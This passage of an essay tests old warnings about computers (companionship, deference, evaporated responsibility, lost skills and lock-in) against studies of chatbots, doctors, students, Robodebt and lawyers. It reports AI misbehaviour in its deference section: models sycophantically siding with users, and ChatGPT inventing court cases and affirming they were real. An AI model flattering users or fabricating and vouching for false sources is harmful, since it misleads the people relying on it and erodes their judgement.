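The effect may depend on how people use the chatbot. In the Guangzhou study, users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even after accounting for how often they used it. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt supported by a chatbot were later less lonely in one respect, but also became more anxious about dealing with people. That anxiety predicted more loneliness. These studies are all observational, so the problem with the imaginary town applies to them too.

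What a person would otherwise be doing probably matters as much. A first-year student is surrounded by people who also want friends, and the Canadian trial suggests that an evening with a chatbot is a poor substitute for meeting one of them. A housebound widower may have no alternative, so a chatbot would displace less human company. Colby made the same comparison for hospital patients. Whether a chatbot would help the widower is still a guess, because according to Dunn nobody yet knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

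### The verdict

Machine company seems to replace some human company, as Turkle predicted, but the measured effect is small. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people gave up AI for two weeks, and 42 per cent of their written answers described little or no change in their social lives. The effect could be larger among people who use companion apps every day, but nobody has run a comparable trial on them. The rival forecast has held for the hour after a conversation but, so far, mostly not for the following weeks.

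Turkle was only partly right about the cause. She expected people to prefer a machine's affection because they wouldn't have to give anything in return. The best evidence of displacement comes from people who take recipe questions and work problems to a machine, and so lose contact with each other without having sought its affection. Convenience matters in both cases, since asking ChatGPT avoids the small awkwardness of bothering someone, but this is much less dramatic than machines replacing confidants and lovers, as she describes.

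Her older argument about phones may describe a bigger change. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed sound recordings from more than 2,000 people and found that the number of words they spoke per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, or 28 per cent in total. Pfeifer suspects that typing replaced some of the talk, as Turkle wrote in 2011, though texting a friend is still human company. Since the decline was well under way before ChatGPT existed, a further fall in conversation after 2022 would not by itself show that chatbots caused it.

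## Weizenbaum's and Wiener's warning that people would defer to machines and no one would answer for the result

Weizenbaum worried at least as much about people who go to machines for decisions as about those who go to them for company, the people Turkle wrote about. He worried especially about generals, officials and managers, whose decisions affect everyone else. In his 1972 article in *Science*, he argued that they were handing over their judgement to programs nobody understood, and that nobody would answer for the results.

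### The argument of 1972

Weizenbaum started from programs he respected, such as Dendral and a mathematics program called Mathlab, both of which rested on explicit theories. Unless Mathlab has a bug, a user who thinks its answer is wrong is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, which the user can check. Governments and armies relied instead on what Weizenbaum called "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", which programmers had strung together until they worked, with no theory behind them.

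1. Teams write these systems over many years, and most of the original programmers have left by the time a system comes into use. No single person or small group then understands how it works.
2. The system's decisions therefore follow rules that nobody knows explicitly.
3. Nobody dares to change the rules much, because a large change to a program that nobody understands will probably break it.
4. The people in charge still believe they are making policy, when they are really passing on the program's output.
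5. When a decision turns out badly, no person made it, so no person has to answer for it. In his words, "responsibility has altogether evaporated".

Weizenbaum's father used to end arguments by saying "it is written", but his son could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree with him. Weizenbaum thought the Pentagon's computer systems had no such author, so there was nobody to disagree with. *The Limits of Computation* credits him with foreseeing how hard it would be to contest a computer's decision.

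Wiener had raised a similar fear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), but his concern was speed. The owners of a fast machine might have an off switch and not learn in time that they should use it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Separately, he worried that machines would pursue badly stated goals. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener as having anticipated his argument, but Wiener expected people to understand the machine eventually, while Weizenbaum thought they might never understand it.

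The argument contains two forecasts. The first is that people will accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. That forecast would be wrong if people who got wrong advice did about as well as people who got none. The second is that nobody will answer for harm done by a machine's decision. This one would be wrong if courts and inquiries usually found someone responsible and made them pay. The second forecast is about what happens in practice, because Weizenbaum did not think moral responsibility disappears. Later in the same article he insists that the computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions".

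### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the warning that people would defer to machines, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. A third worked alone. The others could choose to open a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

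| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. People with access to the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, though roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

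The figure of 80 per cent makes people look more deferential than they were. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong too, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves. Many who followed it would have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the damage. Participants consulted the chatbot on about 53 per cent of the puzzles it got wrong. If it made no difference to the others, its net effect on the puzzles where they consulted it was:

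(45.8 − 31.5) ÷ 0.53 ≈ 27 correct answers lost in every 100.

That is still a large effect for a tool that nobody had to use, but it depends on the circumstances. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent among people without the money or the feedback. Because participants got both together, it is unclear which one mattered. If it was the feedback, the improvement would be hard to reproduce in most real decisions, since a manager who follows bad advice may not find out for a year.

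### Doctors and wrong advice

People paid small sums to solve puzzles have little reason to be careful. Doctors have more training and more at stake, so researchers have tested them repeatedly, though with past or invented cases to avoid harming patients.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which predates LLM assistants in medicine, gave the most dramatic result. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists rated only 20 per cent correctly, compared with 80 per cent when the suggestion was right. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent, which means they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion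 was wrong.

Training people about AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose advice was error-free. This gap combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good help, and separating the two would require a third group with no chatbot.

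Showing doctors an LLM's sources has mixed effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then look at an LLM's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their minds. In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor's decision depended on whether they thought at least one source supported the LLM's answer.

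| | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No source seemed to support the LLM | 23 of 25 |
| A source seemed to support the LLM | 8 of 23 |

The researchers did not randomise how convincing the sources looked. A doctor who was already wavering may have read a source more generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. A doctor who changes her mind after reading what looks like good evidence is also not deferring in the way Weizenbaum feared. She can read and judge the evidence, as he could with his father's texts, though she can still be wrong.

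### Advice that agrees with the user

Chatbots also tend to take their users' side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

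The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was readier to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic one came away about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Participants were stating their intentions after a single conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether they apologised. People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep their models sycophantic.

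This is an odd sort of deference, because the user gets their own opinion back in a form that appears to be independent support for it. It may also have little to do with machines. In another of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI, and it influenced both groups about equally. But readers who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more, which fits Weizenbaum's view that the harm comes from properties people attribute to computers.

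### How often people hand over decisions

Experiments can show that people will follow bad advice, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. To study everyday use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic.

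| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had come to hold such a belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
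| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

In the clearest cases of deference, users repeatedly asked what they should say to a partner or relative, and apparently sent what Claude wrote word for word. Some came back upset. One user made a typical complaint, "It wasn't me", about a message Claude had drafted.

The second and third rates are probably too low, because Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time. A user who regretted a message but never told Claude would not be counted. Users rated the conversations with potential for distortion more favourably than average, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether the advice was good for them. These conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but that may be because different people were leaving feedback.

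The low rate for software partly follows from the definition. The researchers were interested in decisions that involve a person's values, so someone who pastes in faulty code without reading it usually would not count. They also note that deference is not harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. Their figures are therefore best read as estimates of how often deference to Claude goes badly wrong in people's personal lives. Nobody has a comparable figure for ordinary deference at work, which is closer to what Weizenbaum was writing about.

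### When people should defer more

People also reject machine advice that they should take. In research that Shaw and Nave cite, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake often stopped using it, though in other studies people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Doctors can be particularly hard to convince. The doctors in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were sceptical of LLM diagnoses that didn't show the evidence behind them.

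Such scepticism can lead to worse decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors, those who could use GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those who could not. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors who did not have it. The doctors who had it either asked it poor questions or did not believe its answers, but they clearly did not defer to it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which doctors did improve with AI help, though again not reliably beyond what the AI achieved alone.

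When doctors do change their minds, the changes are mostly for the better. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, the LLM led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software that reads lung tissue samples, in which pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses with the AI's help and lost accuracy in only 32 of 5,264 readings. Even the puzzle-solvers gained on balance. When the chatbot was right half the time, those with access to it averaged about 51 per cent, against 46 per cent for people working alone.

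In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft describes a study it published in *Science* in October 2026. The study compared its system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist doctors on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while doctors with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

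A short calculation shows what the first pair of numbers implies for a doctor who disagrees with the system. Take 100 hard cases and make the most generous assumption about the doctor, that she is right on all 17 that the system gets wrong. Her other 19 correct answers must then be on cases that the system also gets right. That leaves:

The system is right and she is wrong in 64 cases (83 − 19), while she is right and the system is wrong in 17.

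When only the doctor or the system is right, it is the system at least 79 per cent of the time (64 cases out of 81). A doctor who always trusted her own judgement over the system's would be failing her patients. The advantage may well be smaller in a clinic, because real patients are messier than simulated ones and a generalist would normally send such a difficult case to a specialist. But Weizenbaum's argument barely allows for a program that is usually right even though nobody fully understands it. He assumed that people who could not follow a program's reasoning had no good reason to rely on it. A long record of correct answers is also a good reason, provided someone keeps checking the record.

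### Robodebt

Weizenbaum's second forecast was about organisations, and an Australian scandal that predates LLMs is a good test of it. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits.

The amount of benefit a person could receive depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had figures for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose that someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then correctly reports no income while drawing a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The average comes to:

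13 × $2,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income, the scheme would calculate that this person was entitled to nothing and demand back all 13 payments, or $6,500, even though the person owes nothing. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by asking the employer. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

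In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. Some people presumably paid because they assumed the government's computer had calculated their debts correctly, though fear of debt collectors would also have led people to pay.

The outcome looks like the one Weizenbaum described, but the cause was different. People still understood how the program worked, since its central rule was a single division. Wiener feared that criticism would come too late, but government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that raising debts from averaged income would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of an appeals tribunal, ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The ruling was not public, and the department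 neither appealed it nor stopped the scheme, which ran for over two more years.

The Australian government did eventually answer for the Robodebt scheme, though it took a long time. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was invalid, and it then agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, used emails, minutes and drafts to trace who had known what. Her 2023 report named ministers and senior officials and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

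Most of that money came from taxpayers. An official review found in 2024 that twelve current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct, but several had already left, and those still in their jobs faced penalties such as fines and demotion. By the end of 2025 nobody had stood trial. The state answered for Robodebt, but few of the people who ran it faced serious consequences. Large organisations shielded individuals from blame long before they had computers, by dividing a decision among so many people that each could point to someone else.

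### Invented court cases

Lawyers' use of LLMs provides much clearer evidence. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT for precedents for a brief against the airline Avianca. It supplied several cases that did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether they were real, ChatGPT answered that they were. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking it.

The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over whatever they file. He particularly criticized the two men for standing by their citations after the court had questioned whether the cases existed.

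Castel could reach this decision without knowing how ChatGPT works, because a lawyer who signs a brief is answerable for what it contains. The law often holds people responsible for things they do not understand. An employer can't read an employee's mind but still has to pay for the employee's mistakes. Weizenbaum's argument is therefore weak where it moves from "nobody understands the program" to "nobody is responsible for its output".

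One company did try the argument that Weizenbaum expected. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer named Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay. The chatbot was probably of an older kind than ChatGPT, which was released weeks after the conversation, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology.

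Punishment has not stopped lawyers from trusting chatbots. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected more than 500 rulings on invented citations and similar errors by the end of 2025, many involving people who represented themselves. The filings at issue are a tiny share of the documents that courts receive, but everyone who submitted one had a strong reason to check it and could have done so in minutes.

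Courts were more lenient about their own mistakes. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI in drafting rulings that contained serious errors. Both had withdrawn the rulings, and they promised better checks, but neither paid a fine. People answer for a machine's mistakes more readily when someone above them can make them, which was true of Schwartz and much less true of the Australian ministers.

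The court record also makes accountability look better than it is. An invented case is unusually easy to catch, because the opposing side has every reason to look for it and can search a database. If a manager turns down a job applicant on a chatbot's bad advice, the applicant will probably never learn what happened, and no court will hear about it.

### The verdict on each half

Individuals accept wrong answers from machines, as Weizenbaum expected, and they include doctors as well as people solving puzzles for small payments. How widely this happens outside experiments is uncertain. Weizenbaum thought people deferred to a computer because they could not see how it worked and credited it with powers it lacked. That explanation is only partly right. Doctors deferred most often when they could see sources that seemed to support the answer, and readers gave as much weight to flattery from a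 supposed human as from an AI. Much of the deference he would have condemned is also sensible, because the machine is more often right than the person.

Weizenbaum's claim that responsibility had "altogether evaporated" was wrong. When a machine's mistake is discovered, courts have generally found a person or an organisation to answer for it. A weaker claim, that the individuals in charge of a large system often escape serious consequences, fits Robodebt well. But those in charge of Robodebt escaped because of how governments work, and they could have escaped just as easily under a paper system with the same unlawful rule.

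Robodebt does not support Wiener's warning, because criticism arrived in time and officials disregarded it.

Weizenbaum linked not understanding a system to being unable to challenge it. That link has still not been properly tested, because Robodebt's rule was so simple. If a government let an LLM decide who receives benefits, an inquiry could find out who had bought it and who had ignored the warnings. But it might not be able to find out why the model had refused a particular person, and that person would have little to argue against in an appeal.

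## The warning that people would lose skills and be unable to do without computers

Weizenbaum doubted that a government could switch off benefits software it could not explain. In his 1972 article, he wrote that large computer systems "induce dependence" and that nobody can abandon them past a certain threshold. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician at Berkeley, later warned that individuals might lose their expertise by relying on the kind of reasoning that computers do.

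The two claims are linked, because an organisation can't easily go back to doing work by hand if its staff have forgotten how. But a bank would be unable to run without computers even if all its clerks could still keep accounts on paper, because it has too many accounts.

### Systems that nobody can remove

Weizenbaum gave the mundane example of the operating systems of certain large computers. He wrote that nobody liked these systems, but the computers' owners could not change them much or get rid of them because "too many people have become dependent on them".

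He was more worried about what would happen over generations. People die, so each generation has to relearn what the last one knew and drops some of it, while a computer system only grows. He feared people would end up in a world where what counts as a fact "has long ago been determined and forever fixed".

### Five stages of skill

The Dreyfus brothers described how people acquire skills in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report for the US Air Force, and in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), Stuart Dreyfus illustrates the stages with the example of someone learning to drive.

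1. *Novice.* The driver follows rules that need no judgement, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten.
2. *Advanced beginner.* She starts to notice things that no rule defines exactly, and changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing.
3. *Competent.* So much now seems relevant that she has to choose what to attend to. Leaving a motorway on a curved slip road, she concentrates on her speed and decides whether to brake. Because the choice was hers, she is relieved if it works and shaken if the car starts to skid.
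4. *Proficient.* On a wet bend she feels at once that she is going too fast, but she still has to work out what to do about it.
5. *Expert.* Her foot eases off the accelerator without any decision.

The step beyond competence matters most for the warning. According to the brothers, people take it only by making their own choices and caring about the results. Someone who "seeks the safety of rules" stays at competence, the third stage.

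Their evidence was mostly a description of what skill feels like, plus one demonstration. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests he was not reasoning his way to each move, but it doesn't show what would have happened to his chess if a computer had been choosing his moves for years.

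Dreyfus and Dreyfus gave the warning most clearly in a later essay, *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. They feared that expertise "will be lost through over reliance on calculative rationality", their term for reasoning step by step from rules. They imagined a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and is certain which gun fired a particular one. A court would want him to argue from individual scratches, which is not what he is expert at. The brothers blamed bureaucracy and the prestige of science as well as computers. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes a related worry about teaching programs. Dreyfus thought they were useful for beginners but disastrous later on, because they would keep students following rules.

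### What the claims predict

If the brothers were right, people who have used a machine should do worse without it than people who never had one. Weizenbaum's claim would be wrong if organisations regularly removed systems they had come to rely on.

The five-stage model also implies two things that the brothers did not state as forecasts. Relying on the machine would harm beginners more than experts, because experts have already stored up thousands of situations, while beginners who let the machine choose gain no experience to store. The harm would also depend on how people use the machine, since someone who makes a choice and then asks the machine to check it still gets the experience.

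### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such software at the end of 2021. This comparison was possible because the centres were taking part in a trial that used the software only on some days.

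Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who helped run the study, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance.

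The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and other changes at the time may have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the centre with the highest detection rate beforehand had the largest fall, which would be expected if its earlier rate was partly due to luck.

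The examinations with AI switched on are also revealing. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had kept their old skill, they should have found adenomas with its help in roughly:

28.4 × 1.2 ≈ 34 per cent of patients.

Even with the software running, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than expected. The doctors may have become less attentive on all days, or the patients and the workload may have been different.

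*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which doctors used the software and then had it taken away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

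| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The researchers' statistical analysis showed no reliable change in either group's performance between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. A loss as large as the Polish study's estimate, a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, therefore looks unlikely in Norway.

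Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. They may have looked less carefully while they had its help part of the time and recovered once it was gone, which would be a lapse in attention rather than a lost skill. But the Norwegian measure excluded small polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding them, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

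A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could mask some harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

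### Students and programmers

Using AI might also keep students from learning a skill in the first place. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with only their books and notes, some also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a version that gave hints but not the answer. All then took a test without AI.

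| Compared with books and notes alone | Practice | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

A 17 per cent drop means that a pupil who would have scored 60 scores about 50. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot had used it as what the researchers called a "crutch". Because the versions were assigned at random, the comparison is good evidence that a chatbot's design affects how much people learn from it.

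Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among adults in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In one experiment, some participants used AI on twelve fraction problems while others worked without it, and then everyone did three more problems without AI. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and gave up on more of them. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve, but a person who knew nothing about fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. Some of the gap may therefore be due to more people who were weak at fractions remaining in the AI group.

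*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) estimates the harm at about 0.42 standard deviations across these experiments, which had 1,222 participants. If the groups were otherwise alike, a randomly chosen AI user would do worse than a randomly chosen non-user about 62 times in 100. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Programmers are an important case, because many now use AI all day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who handed the work over to the AI learned least, while those who used it to understand the code tended to score about as well as those without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who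 delegated may have been less interested in learning.

The same problem weakens *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but weaker solvers were probably more likely to ask.

These experiments were all short, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of ordinary schoolwork, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It compares problems students could easily give to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent and what they learned. The study did not randomly assign AI use, but a general decline in motivation would not explain why the declines were larger for some kinds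 of problem than for others.

### The essay study

The study that drew the most headlines was *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Activity in different brain regions was least coordinated in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

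These results show that people put less thought into an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, but not that they lose the ability to write one. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain activity was less coordinated than that of people who had been writing unaided. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, objected that the unaided writers had already practised writing that way three times, while the others were doing it for the first time.

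Their objection means that the study can't be taken as evidence of brain damage. It is less of a problem for the Dreyfus brothers, because the harm their model predicts is missing out on practice.

### When help improves learning

Some people learn more with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without help. Those who had been able to use an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. People who had it generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

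*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) also reports benefits from interactive homework. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, warns in its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance.

Learners may not be able to tell which ways of using AI help them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game with AI advice and then without it. Those who had done best with the advice tended to do worse alone. On average, people who had used the AI played no reliably better afterwards than people who hadn't used it, but they rated their own success higher. The only group with a clear advantage had often explained their thinking to the AI as they played.

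### The calculator objection

Most adults are slow at long division and hardly ever miss it. If chatbots are always available, losing the skills they replace might be just as harmless. The history of calculators is even more encouraging. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at arithmetic on paper. The exception was the fourth grade, when children are about nine and still learning the basic methods.

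The objection is weaker when the tool is available only some of the time. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before AI arrives. With AI they find them in 34 per cent, but once they are used to it, they find them in only 22 per cent when it is off. If AI is on for a share *p* of examinations, patients are no worse off overall when:

34*p* + 22(1 − *p*) ≥ 28, so *p* ≥ 0.5.

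A clinic whose doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without the software would still find more than before if it used the software for nine patients in ten, but fewer if it used it for one in five.

An average can also obscure the most important cases, because machines sometimes stop working when the task is hardest. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

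Chatbots are also less reliable than calculators. A calculator is almost never wrong, so its user doesn't need to check it, but Bastani and colleagues stress that people must check a chatbot's output. Rousse and Scapini, who extend the Dreyfus model to generative AI, argue that expertise is becoming the ability to direct machines while supplying judgement. That may describe today's experts well, but they acquired their judgement by doing the work themselves. A beginner who only directs a machine might never acquire that judgement, and would struggle to notice a plausible mistake. If machines become so reliable that human checking adds nothing, this part of the reply to the calculator objection will fail, and many of the lost skills will matter about as much as long division does now.

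### The verdict on skill

Help from a machine can leave people less able to work alone, as the Dreyfus brothers warned. Randomised trials in mathematics, reading and programming provide good evidence of this for learners who take finished answers. The evidence for experts is weak, because the result of the one Polish study has several possible explanations and a Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. This pattern fits the prediction that beginners suffer more, but the Norwegian trial included both beginners and experts and found no harm to either.

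The brothers were about half right about the cause. They thought the danger was working by explicit rules, as the computer programs of the 1980s did. Modern chatbots don't require their users to follow rules, and the people who learned least had mostly let the machine do the work. But the brothers also thought that skill grows when people make their own choices and live with the results, which explains why those who asked for hints or explanations did better. The much older idea that people learn what they practise also explains this, so the pattern is not strong evidence for the five stages in particular.

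### The verdict on lock-in

Weizenbaum was right that organisations can get stuck with computer systems. The US tax agency has kept its main records of individual taxpayers in one system since the 1960s. It began trying to replace that system around 2000 and still depended on it in 2023.

He was wrong to make this a general rule. In 1973, a year after his article appeared, MIT shut down the time-sharing system on which ELIZA had run, and its users moved to other systems. He also overestimated the danger of making large changes to such systems. In the late 1990s, programmers around the world fixed how old software handled dates so that it would keep working in the year 2000, and there were few serious failures. Replacing or repairing a large system is often slow and expensive, but he claimed more than that.

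It is too early to say whether organisations could give up LLMs. There was a small test in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection authority intervened and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks as a result. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, but partly because people got around the block, so the recovery does not show that they could manage without ChatGPT. They had also been using it for only a few months, and their employers had not yet reorganised work or reduced hiring because of it.

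Companies can usually switch from one LLM to another because most LLMs accept instructions in ordinary language. Companies are therefore less likely to depend on a single product than they were with the operating systems Weizenbaum complained about. They could still grow more dependent on LLMs in general, especially if they stop training junior staff to do work the models now do. A company that did this might not notice the problem until its senior staff retired, and it would then need years to train replacements.

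## Weizenbaum's and Dreyfus's warning that people would come to see themselves as machines

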